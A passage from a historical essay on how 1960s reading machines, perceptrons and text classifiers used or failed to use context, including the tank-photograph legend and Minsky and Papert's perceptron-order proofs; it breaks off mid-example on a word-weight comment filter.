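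Donaldson and Toussaint (1970), in *Use of Contextual Constraints in Recognition of Contour-Traced Handprinted Characters*, tested the use of context on hand-printed characters that their system measured by tracing the outlines. Using the frequencies of single letters, pairs and triples, they reduced the error rate by a factor of two to four compared with ignoring context. Considering only the most probable pairs and triples saved much computation without reducing accuracy.

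In 1967 Raviv published a method that works through a text one letter at a time. According to Toussaint's account, the machine stores a probability for each of the 26 letters that the previous character could be. For each letter k that the current character could be, it multiplies the probability of each possible previous letter by how often k follows that letter, and adds the products. It then multiplies this sum by the probability of the observed shape given k, and scales the 26 results so that they total 1. These results replace the stored probabilities when the machine moves to the next character, so the storage does not grow with the length of the text.

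Suppose the machine has identified a T with certainty, and the next shape fits H and A equally well. If, to use invented frequencies, H follows T 30% of the time and A follows it 5% of the time, the probability of H is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. In the word CAT, the same shape comes after a C. If H and A each follow C 15% of the time, each has a probability of 50%. The final T would help, but Raviv's method has not reached it yet. *Decision Making in Context* (Haralick, 1983) describes a fuller method that adds a similar calculation running backwards from the end of the text. If T follows A 15% of the time and H only 2%, the probability of A rises to 88%.

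A simpler version of Raviv's method discards the 26 probabilities and treats the last decision as certain. Toussaint reports that Hanson, Riseman and Fisher found it made more errors than a classifier that used no context beyond the frequencies of single letters. His own group ran the same comparison on large passages of text under widely varying conditions and found that the simpler version made fewer errors than that classifier and did virtually as well as Raviv's full method.

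Toussaint does not explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that a wrong decision misleads the next one. If the machine takes an O for a Q, it will give a high probability to U as the next letter, and may then misread that letter too. A method that relies on its last decision should therefore do worse when the underlying classifier is poor. The result from Toussaint's group is the better guide because it comes from a wider range of conditions, but Hanson and his colleagues' result is still evidence that adding context can make recognition worse.

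### Searching for the best sequence

The Viterbi algorithm, which Forney and Neuhoff applied to text in the 1970s, chooses the letters of a word together. It finds the sequence with the highest total score when the word's probability in the formula is replaced by a product of letter-pair probabilities. A ten-letter word has 26¹⁰ possible spellings, about 140 trillion, which is too many for a computer to score individually.

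The algorithm relies on the fact that the best sequence ending in, say, E at the fifth position must begin with the best sequence ending in some letter at the fourth. At each position it needs to keep only 26 candidates, one for each final letter. To extend them, it computes for every new letter v

score(v) = log P(shape | v) + the largest value, over all previous letters u, of [score(u) + log P(v | u)],

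and records which u gave the largest value. At the end of the word it takes the highest of the 26 scores and follows the records back to the beginning. This takes about 6,000 comparisons for ten letters. Shinghal and Toussaint (1979), in *Experiments in Text Recognition with the Modified Viterbi Algorithm*, tested a version on machine-printed text that limits the search further. Toussaint says that considering only the few most likely alternatives for each character gives the same performance with far less computation.

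The most probable sequence of letters can differ from the sequence made by choosing the most probable letter at each position. Haralick traces the difference to the loss function. Suppose that, given the evidence, TIE has a probability of 40%, THE 35% and SHE 25%. If one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong, the machine should choose TIE. If each wrong letter adds the same loss, it should choose THE, because T is 75% likely in the first position and H is 60% likely in the second. The Viterbi algorithm minimises the first kind of loss, and Haralick's two-directional method minimises the second. He also shows that if a designer assumes that neighbouring letters are independent, deciding each letter separately minimises both.

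Toussaint judged the modified Viterbi algorithm the best of the letter-sequence methods, but called these methods mediocre at correcting errors. Dictionary methods corrected errors very well but needed a great deal of storage and computation. He described a hybrid that accepts the Viterbi answer if it is in the dictionary and otherwise scores dictionary words. The hybrid needed half the resources of the dictionary method, without a noticeable increase in errors.

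The comparison is different for Mrs Coak, because OA and AK are both ordinary pairs in English. If the pairs in COOK are together three times as probable as those in COAK, the letters' advantage of 45 to 1 in favour of COAK outweighs this, and her name is read correctly. A method that corrects less also erases fewer unusual names, but this benefit will hardly affect an average error rate on ordinary text.

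### Using the grammar of a programming language

Programs written in FORTRAN, an early programming language, offered stricter context because every statement must obey a formal grammar. A group at the Stanford Research Institute wanted to read such programs by machine from handwritten coding sheets. *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Duda, Hart and Munson, 1967) reported that people misread between 1% and 5% of hand-printed characters in random order, but only a small fraction of 1% in meaningful text.

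For each character, their classifier passed on a list of alternatives with a confidence for each, instead of a single answer. In one test on 828 characters, the correct label came first 77% of the time but was among the first four 95% of the time. A second program looked for the highest-confidence combination of alternatives that formed a legal statement. It first matched the beginning of the line against the language's control words, such as GO TO, and then applied the rules for that type of statement.

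In a small trial, the group ran five handwritten GO TO statements through the whole system. The classifier's first choices were wrong for 15 of the 34 characters, or 44%, which was much worse than usual. It read GO TO 1150 as FO T3 115P. It had read five of the nine slightly shifted views of the last character as P and only one as zero. The grammar program chose the zero because a statement label must consist of digits. After this analysis, only one character in the five statements was wrong, an error rate of 3%.

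The recognition program turned GO TO 988 into GO TO 788, which is also valid FORTRAN, and a computer that ran the code might jump to the wrong line. Grammar rules can remove only errors that produce invalid statements. Duda and colleagues mentioned that the recognition program might also use a list of the labels that occur elsewhere in the FORTRAN code, which would expose the error unless another line happened to be numbered 788.

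The trial was too small and too easy to establish a general error rate. All the statements belonged to one of the simplest types, and the researchers had inserted the spaces by hand. Duda and Hart published their work on context analysis in 1968. According to Mendon-Plasek, Munson reported 80% accuracy on single characters from new writers around that time, and the group hoped that combining better classification with FORTRAN's grammar would raise this to 99%.

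### Toussaint's case for a wider view

Toussaint thought that pattern recognition had gone wrong by copying the physical sciences, which look for solutions that do not depend on context. He illustrated the importance of context with a drawing of a cow's head. Most people cannot recognise the head however long they look at it, but they find it easily once they have seen the surrounding picture. He concluded that further analysis of the same data cannot solve some problems, which require "widening the context in which the problem is viewed". His mathematical example was that the two measurements that work best together may not be the two that work best alone.

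For reading machines, the results support him up to a point. Bledsoe and Browning gained far more from the dictionary than from repositioning the letters. But Toussaint cites experiments in which using more than the two previous letters did not notably reduce errors, although other research had found that knowing up to about 32 preceding letters makes English more predictable.

Letter statistics and grammar cannot resolve some ambiguities. In one of Toussaint's figures, a sentence ends with PAPER and a word that could be CUP or CLIP. Both are English words that follow PAPER naturally, but the word is probably CUP at a picnic and probably CLIP in an office with a desk full of papers. To choose between them, a machine would need information about where the people are, which Toussaint acknowledged was harder for computers to use than letter statistics or grammar.

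Toussaint also warned that context can make people perceive what is "actually not there". In a well-known illusion, a few angles arranged around an empty space make viewers see a bright white triangle whose edges are not drawn. Listeners also hear speech sounds that are missing from a recording if the surrounding words make them obvious. He quotes the psychologists Warren and Warren, who observed that the mechanisms behind such illusions also allow people to interpret ambiguous signals correctly.

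His evidence for the warning came from human perception, but Bledsoe and Browning's GREAT shows the same effect in a machine, because only the A of its five letters was on the page. The same dictionary calculation that supplies a missing letter in one word can supply a false one in the next. A reading machine could at least mark every word it had changed, so that a clerk who knew Mrs Coak could restore her name.

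## The tank photographs: the legend and the documented experiments, 1960 to 1964

Around 1960, engineers also began to train machines to find ships, aircraft and vehicles in aerial photographs, because reconnaissance flights brought back more film than analysts could examine. The best-known story about a spurious feature is set in this work. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the US Army wanted a neural network, a classifier made of simple units joined by adjustable weights, to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs from the same collection correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

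If the tank story is true, it is one of the earliest known examples of shortcut learning. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source for it. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, describes a search that lasted more than five years and concludes that the failure probably never happened. But several groups did work on aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and some of their reports survive.

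### Versions that contradict each other

Branwen collected more than twenty versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks appear on sunny days in some and on cloudy days in others. In Blay Whitby's version (2012), the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the angle of the shadows distinguished the two sets. In Gordon Rugg's (2007), the network had to tell NATO tanks in sunny Arizona from Warsaw Pact tanks on the winter steppe, and it failed in front of a military audience. Chris Brew remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of networks. Many tellers warn that the story may be untrue, and those who cite a source usually cite another retelling.

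The versions also differ in what goes wrong. In some, the network overfits and fails an ordinary held-out test, while in others it passes that test by using a shortcut.

The earliest printed version that Branwen found is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart. They called the story a "legend" from the early days of the perceptron, a type of learning machine. Hubert Dreyfus retold it that year in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, without the word "legend". The book's 1972 first edition does not contain the story. A similar account had appeared in a BBC documentary in November 1991.

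The brothers used the story to make a philosophical point that doesn't depend on whether the tank failure happened. They argued that the network had not exactly failed to generalise, since it could equally be said to have used a different definition of the category all along. They thought a network would generalise in the ways we find appropriate only if its structure and upbringing were like those of a human brain. This is close to Selfridge's view that significance comes from experience.

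Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave another cause in a talk recorded in 2011. He said somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker. He did not name the institution or the researchers.

Minsky recalled a second case in more detail. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that in one of the lower corners, one set had single whole notes and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and told him he had guessed right. This is better evidence than the tank story because Minsky claimed to have found the cue himself. But it is still a recollection. Minsky didn't name the friend or give a date, and he was unsure whether the corner was the left or the right. He also didn't mention anyone testing the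 perceptron with the corner covered.

### Fredkin's question

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the tank story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody presented a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up afterwards and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

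The net may well have been a perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. A simple perceptron has a grid of light sensors and a layer of intermediate units, each wired to several sensors more or less at random. A unit switches on if enough of its sensors are lit. The machine adds up the weights of the units that are on and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Training changes those weights whenever the answer is wrong. A demonstration attached to the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) showed the process with sheets of paper, using ten units trained by hand to distinguish a P from an E in four positions each.

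Such a machine can easily end up sorting photographs by brightness alone. In a hypothetical example, each of 1,000 units is wired to ten sensors and switches on if at least five are lit. A bright photograph that lights 60% of the sensors, scattered evenly over the grid, switches on about 834 units, while a dim one that lights 40% switches on about 367. With the same weight on every unit and a threshold of 600 units, the machine separates the two sets perfectly without responding to any shapes.

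Fredkin therefore identified a specific failure and a plausible mechanism for it, whereas Ware had given only a general warning in 1955. But Fredkin did not say anyone tested his objection, and the evidence that he raised it in the early 1960s is his own memory from fifty years later, when he already knew the legend.

### What the Mark I Perceptron could see

In March 1961 Albert Murray of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo reported trials of the laboratory's Mark I perceptron on simplified aerial scenes. He explained in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* that the machine could not use real photographs because its grid had only 20 by 20 sensors, each either on or off, which would have turned a good photograph into a jumble of black spots. He and his colleague John Hay therefore traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes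 onto the grid.

They trained half of the machine on the silhouette of a ship and tested each condition 12 times, with the pictures in different positions. It detected the ship every time on a clear background. It detected the ship in 20 of 24 trials when they added random lines or dots to imitate glare on the sea. It also reported a ship in 3 of the 12 trials that showed only lines, but in none of the trials that showed only dots.

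A harder test used an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective wall around a parking place. The machine detected this combination in 11 of 12 trials. It never responded to an empty revetment, on which it had also received some training, but it gave a false alarm in 2 of 12 trials with an aircraft alone.

These machines could hardly have learned the weather, because the silhouettes had no sky and every object was equally black. But the people who traced the photographs had already decided which part of each was the ship. A machine working on real photographs could have picked up something other than the ship at that step.

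Even so, the machine made odd errors in one preliminary test. After training only on the letter X, it detected all ten X's but also responded to 53 of 90 other letters. It accepted every E and every O but only one K in ten, although a K looks much more like an X to a human reader. Murray did not explain the pattern. The machine may have been responding to something like the amount or spread of the black area, but testing that would have required letters matched for area.

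Murray expected training on non-targets to reduce false alarms, but he pointed out that there are so many possible non-targets that any practical amount of training could include only a small sample of them.

The legend is about military tanks, but in this paper the word "tank" appears only in "tank farm", a site where oil is stored. Murray represented a tank farm by a regular grid of dots. The machine recognised the grid in at least 95% of trials at the size used in training, but in only 20% when he added the lines.

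A paper attached to the CIA memorandum, apparently from the Cornell group, describes a system for finding objects in photographs and turning them into standardised silhouettes. In a test on artificial silhouettes of this kind, the classifier correctly identified 59 of 60 "tanks" and all 240 aircraft, which were of four types. The "tanks" may not have been army tanks either, because the paper elsewhere gives storage tanks as an example of the objects in question.

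### Philco's tank detector and the Laplacian

A project at Philco, an electronics company, used images of real army tanks. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled in 1991 that his group designed a network with three layers of threshold units in 1962 and 1963. Each unit in the first layer took input from one small region of the image, and the regions overlapped. The next two layers combined the results using weights that the group calculated from statistics of the training images, whereas Rosenblatt corrected weights after each mistake. Kanal and N. C. Randall published the method in 1964 as *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*.

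According to Kanal, the system worked well enough on tanks in aerial photographs that the Army agency funding the project classified the final reports. Branwen notes that the 1964 paper used about as many images as there are in some versions of the legend. The photographs also appear to have been taken from a low altitude in similar lighting, and there is no mention of a failure in the paper or in Kanal's recollection.

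The group wanted a machine to screen a large film archive by picking out the parts that a person should look at. Harley, Kanal and Randall described the task in a 1968 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They assumed frames of 1,000 by 1,000 feet with a resolution of one foot, or a million picture elements. A target of 12 by 25 feet takes up 300 of them, or 0.03% of the frame. A classifier given the whole frame at once would therefore get nearly all its data from the surroundings, and the average brightness would depend almost entirely on things other than the tank.

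Philco's engineers had considered brightness before the 1964 paper. In a 1962 study for the same programme, Harley, Bryan, Kanal and colleagues discussed correcting images for altitude and brightness before classification. One operation they examined was the Laplacian, a filter that responds to sudden local changes. They wrote that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with gradual changes across the image, which they thought mattered little for screening. A tank is small and has sharp edges, so the filter should keep most of what identifies it.

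In its simplest digital form, the filter multiplies each cell's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the cells above, below, left and right of it. The table shows the filter applied to a bright spot on a darker background.

| Patch | Centre | Four neighbours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20, 22, 18, 20 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| 30 added to every cell | 80 | 50, 52, 48, 50 | 320 − 200 = 120 |
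| Every cell multiplied by 1.5 | 75 | 30, 33, 27, 30 | 300 − 120 = 180 |

Adding a constant k to every cell adds 4k to the first term and 4k to the sum of the neighbours, so the output stays the same. A steady slope in brightness also has no effect on the output, because the extra light on one side of the cell offsets the missing light on the other.

The last row shows a cue that the filter leaves in place. Stronger sunlight tends to multiply the light from a scene rather than add a constant to it, which raises the contrast. Philco's system then reduced its images to black and white. If it marked every cell with an output above, say, 150, it would mark this spot in strong light but not in weak light, and the number of marks could still reveal the weather. Shadows have sharp edges, so they also survive the filter, as do tyre tracks, the texture of the ground and scratches on the film. The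 Laplacian would have removed a constant difference in darkness between two rolls of film, but not the shadows in Whitby's version or the notes in the corner of Minsky's chorales.

Branwen doubts that a network working on Philco's black-and-white images could have learned overall brightness. Applying the Laplacian before reducing the photographs to black and white protected against this. The reduction alone would not have, because with a fixed threshold a brighter photograph produces more white.

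A filter in the paper attached to the CIA's memorandum handles contrast better. It marks a point as part of an object if its brightness is more than two standard deviations from the average of the points in a square frame around it. Multiplying every brightness by 1.5 increases both the difference and the standard deviation by half, so the decision usually stays the same. The rule also sets a minimum difference, which matters where the surroundings are nearly uniform. The designers chose this filter to separate objects from their backgrounds and did not mention that differences in lighting could mislead.

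The Stanford Research Institute, which also worked on the FORTRAN reader, took a photographic approach. A project report on its website describes experiments on removing the grey scale from aerial photographs and producing solid outlines before recognition.

### Tanks against natural terrain

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a report in the CIA's files by a contractor whose name is redacted, includes a test much like the one in the legend. "Prenormalization" here meant normalising the position and rotation of objects.

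The contractor's scanner moved a narrow slit across the photograph at many angles and recorded how much light came through. Moving or turning an object changes when its signal appears but not the shape of the signal, so the equipment measured the shape and ignored the timing. It passed these measurements to a computer simulating CONFLEX I, a machine related to the perceptron that learned by adjusting weights. The contractor used a simulation because CONFLEX I's memory had broken down.

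After training on tanks and on backgrounds of natural terrain and other man-made objects, the system correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds in new photographs. The contractor reported an overall accuracy of 84.3%. These figures imply that about five in six test photographs contained tanks, so answering "tank" every time would have scored about 83%. The average of the tank and background rates, 75%, is a fairer measure because guessing would score 50% on it.

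The contractor then tested whether rotation affected the result. The system recognised 45 of 50 tanks in the standard position, and 45, 45 and 43 of 52 at the other three right-angle rotations. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the normalisation seems to have worked for rotation.

The contractor did control for light in one experiment, by giving simple shapes such as triangles and semicircles the same transparent area so that the machine could not separate them by how much light each let through. The machine learned to distinguish an octagon from a circle in three passes through the training examples, but needed more than twice as many for some pairs that look easier to a person, such as a triangle and a semicircle. The contractor attributed this partly to the scanner's inconsistency.

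The tank photographs had no similar control. The circuits compared the slit's signal with reference curves using a version of the correlation coefficient, which in its standard form is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast. Even if this protected the system from differences in average light, the system could still have used the texture of the ground or the vegetation around the tanks. The contractor listed the surrounding imagery among the factors that still needed checking.

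### How a question may have become a story

Branwen suggests that the talk Fredkin heard was about the Philco project. On this account, the speaker could not answer his question on the spot. Somebody repeated the question, and with each retelling the possible flaw sounded more like an actual one. Philco's engineers could not correct the story because the Army had classified their results and, as Kanal recalled, moved the promised funding to another group. Later tellers invented the missing details, and a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, whose writings made it famous.

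This is plausible, but Branwen has no document linking Fredkin to Kanal and Randall. Fredkin remembered a "random net", which fits a perceptron better than Philco's network, with its planned regions and calculated weights. If the talk took place after the 1962 study, Philco's engineers also had a good answer, because they had already examined a way to remove absolute brightness. Branwen argues that if another Army project were the source, its reports would probably have surfaced by now. But the CIA has since released reports on both the perceptron and CONFLEX, and one describes a test on tanks. Fredkin may have heard a talk by any of these groups, or by one that left no report.

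Nobody has found a report of the failure, and nobody who describes it claims to have been there. In the early 1960s, however, an engineering team treated absolute brightness as irrelevant and chose a filter that removes it. If Fredkin's memory is right, a listener in the same period also saw how brightness could mislead a network.

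## Why single words and local features cannot settle meaning, 1960 to 1969

Overall brightness has nothing to do with whether a photograph contains a tank, so a designer can filter it out. In the 1960s, researchers also encountered features that are relevant to the answer but not enough to determine it alone. For example, a word may have two senses, and a sudden change in brightness may mark the edge of a block or of its shadow.

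### Sorting abstracts by their words

In 1961 M. E. Maron, an American researcher in information retrieval, published a test of whether a computer could identify a document's subject from its words. Mary Elizabeth Stevens describes the experiment in *Automatic Indexing* (1965), a survey she wrote for the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

Maron designed 32 subject categories for abstracts of computing publications. He removed articles and prepositions, words that occurred fewer than three times, and words common throughout the field, such as "data" and "computer", which left about 1,000 words. He then counted how often each word occurred in each category of a first group of 260 abstracts, and picked 90 clue words whose counts peaked in one category.

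To classify an abstract, the computer applied Bayes' rule to the clue words in it:

P(category | words) is proportional to P(category) × P(first word | category) × P(second word | category) × …

The multiplication assumes that, within a category, the presence of one word makes no other word more or less likely. Statisticians now call this method naive Bayes. In an invented example, abstracts on machine translation and on programming are equally common. "Language" occurs in 40% of translation abstracts and 20% of programming abstracts, while "compiler" occurs in 1% of translation abstracts and 20% of programming abstracts. For an abstract with both words, the computer calculates 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 for translation and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for programming, so it chooses programming by ten to one. That is correct, but "language" still counted two to one in favour of translation, although next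 to "compiler" it almost certainly means a programming language. The method gives a word the same weight whatever other words appear with it, so those words can outweigh it but cannot change how it counts.

Maron's computer correctly classified 84.6% of 247 abstracts from the first group. Of 145 new abstracts, 20 contained no clue words and 40 contained only one. The computer correctly classified 44 of the remaining 85, or 51.8%. Guessing among 32 categories would succeed about 3% of the time, so the words carried a good deal of information. Accuracy rose from 48.7% for abstracts with one clue word to 100% for those with six or more. These last two figures probably describe the first group, since no whole number of correct answers among the 40 new abstracts with one clue word gives 48.7%.

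Harold Borko and Myrna Bernick of the System Development Corporation, a computing research company, repeated the test with 21 new categories. Using Maron's clue words, his formula was right on 79.6% of the first group and 45.5% of the new abstracts. Using 90 words that Borko and Bernick had chosen by frequency, it was right on 62.7% and 58.0%. They judged Maron's words "decidedly specific to the documents from which they were derived". Testing on held-out abstracts had exposed overfitting. With the same 90 words, Borko and Bernick's own formula, which also added up weighted scores for single words, was right on 55.9% of the new abstracts. A better way of weighting single words would probably not have helped much.

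Single words worked better for classifying news. The NIST survey reports that Swanson's program sorted about 1,200 brief news items into 20 subjects, using lists of words that each indicated only one subject. The program missed 7% of the correct subjects and added irrelevant ones equal to about 17% of the total. Stevens thought the items' brevity and factual language had helped. She also called tests on abstracts or very short articles "seriously misleading" as a guide to full text, where writers use synonyms and figures of speech and leave much unstated.

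### The box in the pen

A translation program has to choose between the senses of a single word, which is harder than finding the subject of a document. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who had worked on machine translation, illustrated the difficulty in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen", and John is very happy. Bar-Hillel asked how a computer could know that the pen was a playpen and not a writing instrument.

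Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had proposed that a computer could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader. A reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen because he knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, and these sizes aren't given in the story.

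Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the computer this knowledge. He called that a demand for a universal encyclopedia and dismissed it as "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer them in the same circumstances.

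He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could make the choice. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from text and can pick the playpen, so he was wrong about what programs could ever do, but his account of what the choice requires still holds. He offered no measurements and admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur. A whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as some did occur, a translation service that promised human quality would need a human editor.

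Bar-Hillel also saw that an editor might miss some of the errors. A translation program for scientific papers could use a glossary that gave each word its usual sense in one subject. A Russian word in a chemistry paper almost always has the same English equivalent, but the program would use that equivalent in the rare exceptions too, and produce a sentence that made sense but was wrong. Relying on word frequencies could similarly turn Mrs Coak into Mrs Cook.

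Another pair of Bar-Hillel's sentences is closer to Maron's problem. A program might consult a thesaurus, find that "pen" and "inkstand" both belong under writing, and correctly translate "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand" into French as *plume*, a writing pen. It would also use *plume* for "The inkstand was in the pen", where Bar-Hillel took "pen" to mean an enclosure. The two sentences contain the same words, so no method that ignores word order can tell them apart, however much data it has.

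Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, read the argument in an earlier report and answered it before Bar-Hillel published this version. Masterman (1959), in *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, objected that he had made up his examples by reversing ordinary sentences such as "The pen is in the box". She reported that English speakers did not understand the reversed sentences when they heard them. She thought a fair counterexample had to be understandable to people and come from a real text, with at least a page of the surrounding text. She also thought a thesaurus program could handle the reversed sentences if it had an entry for "in" and information about how the words were grouped.

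Masterman's remedy is to add a feature that combines the word with its place in the sentence. A program could then treat a pen as an enclosure whenever something is in it, which gives the right answer for both inkstand sentences. But this rule would fail on "The ink was in the pen". To avoid that error, the program needs the information that ink goes into writing pens and inkstands do not, which is the sort of fact Bar-Hillel had in mind.

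Her demand for real texts was reasonable, because a few invented sentences cannot show how often a method will fail. She looked for natural examples and found no reversals, but she found inversions and omitted words that she thought no translation program then in use, including her own unit's, could handle. One example was the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*. Although she rejected Bar-Hillel's examples, she agreed with him that existing programs could not cope with departures from the usual sentence patterns.

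### How many points a test must examine

Similar questions about images led to mathematical proofs. Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician, wanted to know what a perceptron could recognise if it had the best possible weights. In the perceptrons of the previous section, each intermediate unit looks at a few points of the picture and switches on or off. Minsky and Papert called such a unit a predicate, meaning a test whose result is 1 or 0. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the tests and α₁, α₂ and so on their weights, the machine decides that a picture X has the property when

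α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the order of a property as the smallest number k for which such a sum gives the right answer on every picture when no test examines more than k points. The number of tests is unlimited.

They noted that a Bayesian decision from independent pieces of evidence also reduces to a weighted sum. Taking logarithms turns the product in Maron's formula into such a sum. When his program decided between two categories, it was therefore a perceptron of order 1, with words in place of points.

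A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A machine can check this by testing every set of three points on a line for a white point between two black ones. If each test has a weight of −1, the total is 0 for a convex figure and −1 or less for any other. Each test examines three points, so convexity has order at most 3, although it seems to be a property of the whole shape.

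Adding tests of two points makes it possible to tell whether a figure's area is exactly M points. Tests of single points can only show whether the area is above or below some limit. The number of pairs of black points grows with the square of the area, so suitable weights on single points and pairs, plus a constant, give the total −(n − M)², where n is the number of black points. This total is 0 when n = M and negative otherwise.

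| Property of the picture | Order |
|---|---|
| It has more than M black points | 1 |
| It has exactly M black points | 2 |
| It is a convex figure | at most 3 |
| It is the outline of a circle | at most 4 |
| Its number of black points is odd | the number of points in the whole grid |
| It is connected, all in one piece | grows without limit as the grid grows |

### Why connectedness has no finite order

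In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert begin with machines that add up the results of many tests, each covering only a small region, and compare the total with a threshold. They draw a long figure in two pieces and change it at the ends. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. If the machine classifies the original figure and the two single changes correctly, each single change must raise the total enough to pass the threshold. No test covers both ends, so changing both raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The machine therefore wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

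This proof does not cover tests that examine a few points far apart. The argument for these tests uses a grid of 2m + 1 rows and 4m² columns in which every odd-numbered row is black. Only black squares in the m even-numbered rows can connect the black rows, so the figure is connected only if each even-numbered row has at least one. A machine that recognises connectedness must therefore also answer the simpler question of whether every even-numbered row contains a black square.

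Suppose no test examines more than k squares. Rearranging the black squares within an even-numbered row never changes the correct answer, so averaging the weights over all such rearrangements gives a machine that still works. Its total now depends only on how many black squares each of these rows contains. The number of ways to choose j squares from x is a polynomial in x of degree j, so the total is a polynomial in these counts, of degree at most k.

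With m = 2, the grid has 16 columns and five rows, two of them bridges. The first bridge row has (t − 1)² black squares and the second has (t − 3)². As t goes from 0 to 4, the counts are 1 and 9, 0 and 4, 1 and 1, 4 and 0, and 9 and 1. The figure is therefore connected when t is 0, 2 or 4 and disconnected when t is 1 or 3. The total has to cross the threshold four times, so it must be a polynomial in t of degree at least four. Because the counts are quadratic in t, the degree is at most 2k, so k must be at least 2.

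The same construction works for any m. Row i gets (t − (2i − 1))² black squares, and the total must cross the threshold 2m times, so k must be at least m. A larger grid allows a larger m, so no fixed k is enough. Minsky and Papert state that for a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join, some tests would each have to examine many hundreds of points.

Other kinds of machine can check connectedness easily. A program that traces boundaries one step at a time needs very little memory to do it, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The perceptron, by contrast, makes all its tests independently and then adds up the results.

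### A figure among other figures

Most of these properties are also finite order only in a clean picture with nothing else in it. Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote in *1968–1969 Progress Report* that very few of the finite-order properties "remain finite order in the context of other figures, or of noise". The report reprints this from the previous year's summary of their results.

A second figure can make the convexity test fail. If a picture contains two separate squares, a line from one to the other crosses white space, so the picture fails the test even though both squares are convex. This example defeats only one test, whereas the result about context is stronger because it rules out every set of tests up to any fixed size. Simple properties can also become hard to test when combined. Checking whether region A contains more black points than region C has order 1, as does checking whether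 region B contains more than C. But Minsky and Papert proved that the order of "both A and B contain more than C" grows without limit as the regions grow.

Murray's perceptron nevertheless usually found a ship among random lines or dots. This is consistent with the theorems, which are about answering correctly for every possible picture on grids of any size. A machine that cannot do this may still do well on the pictures it usually receives. The theorems do not give an expected error rate on aerial photographs, for example.

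The progress report for 1968 and 1969 turned from ideal figures to camera images. Most earlier scene-analysis programs had followed a fixed sequence. They removed noise, sharpened and extracted features such as edges, grouped the features into objects and then identified the objects. Minsky and Papert reported that this did not work well in practice, because each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. They wrote that the "basic grammar of the problem is too context-dependent".

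Their group's measurements show what they meant. Arnold Griffith recorded the brightness along lines across a picture of three white cubes on a dark background. The brightness changed at the edges of the cubes, but also at a crack between two of them, at the boundaries of shadows, where one cube reflected another, and at a spot of dirt on a corner. A program that treats every such change as the edge of an object will find objects that are not there. These errors are context failures, because the right interpretation of a change in brightness depends on the lighting and nearby objects.

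Minsky and Papert wanted later stages to be able to correct earlier ones. If a program has found most of a block, it can calculate where the missing edges should be and recheck only those places. That would mean checking tens of places instead of thousands, and a faint edge is easier to confirm when its expected location is known. They reported that Griffith had a complete working system of this kind. Another program, by Richard Orban, used the shapes of corners and the relative brightness of regions to remove shadow boundaries. It missed some shadows but was conservative about removing real edges.

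They gave no error rates for either program, and said they had too little experience with this approach to discuss it in general terms. The complete chain of programs they described, from finding outlines to recognising wedges and blocks, still ran in a fixed sequence. So the report explains clearly why features need context, but gives much weaker evidence that the remedy works.

The group had the same trouble with text. Eugene Charniak's program CARPS solved calculus problems in English and could work out how fast two trains were separating. It failed on a textbook exercise about a ladder leaning against a house with its foot "moving away", because it lacked the kind of everyday knowledge Bar-Hillel had described, in this case that the foot would move along the ground.

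### Four sentences that no list of word weights can sort

The argument about the ends of a figure applies equally to words. In an invented example, a comment filter should flag "I hate gay people" and "I love racists" but not "I love gay people" or "I hate racists". It adds up a weight for each word and flags a comment if the total is above a threshold θ. Let h and l be the weights of "hate" and "love", r the weight of "racists", and g the combined weight of "gay" and "people". The word "I" occurs in all four sentences, so its weight can be part of the threshold. The filter then has to satisfy

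h + g > θ ("I hate gay people")

l + r > θ ("I love racists")

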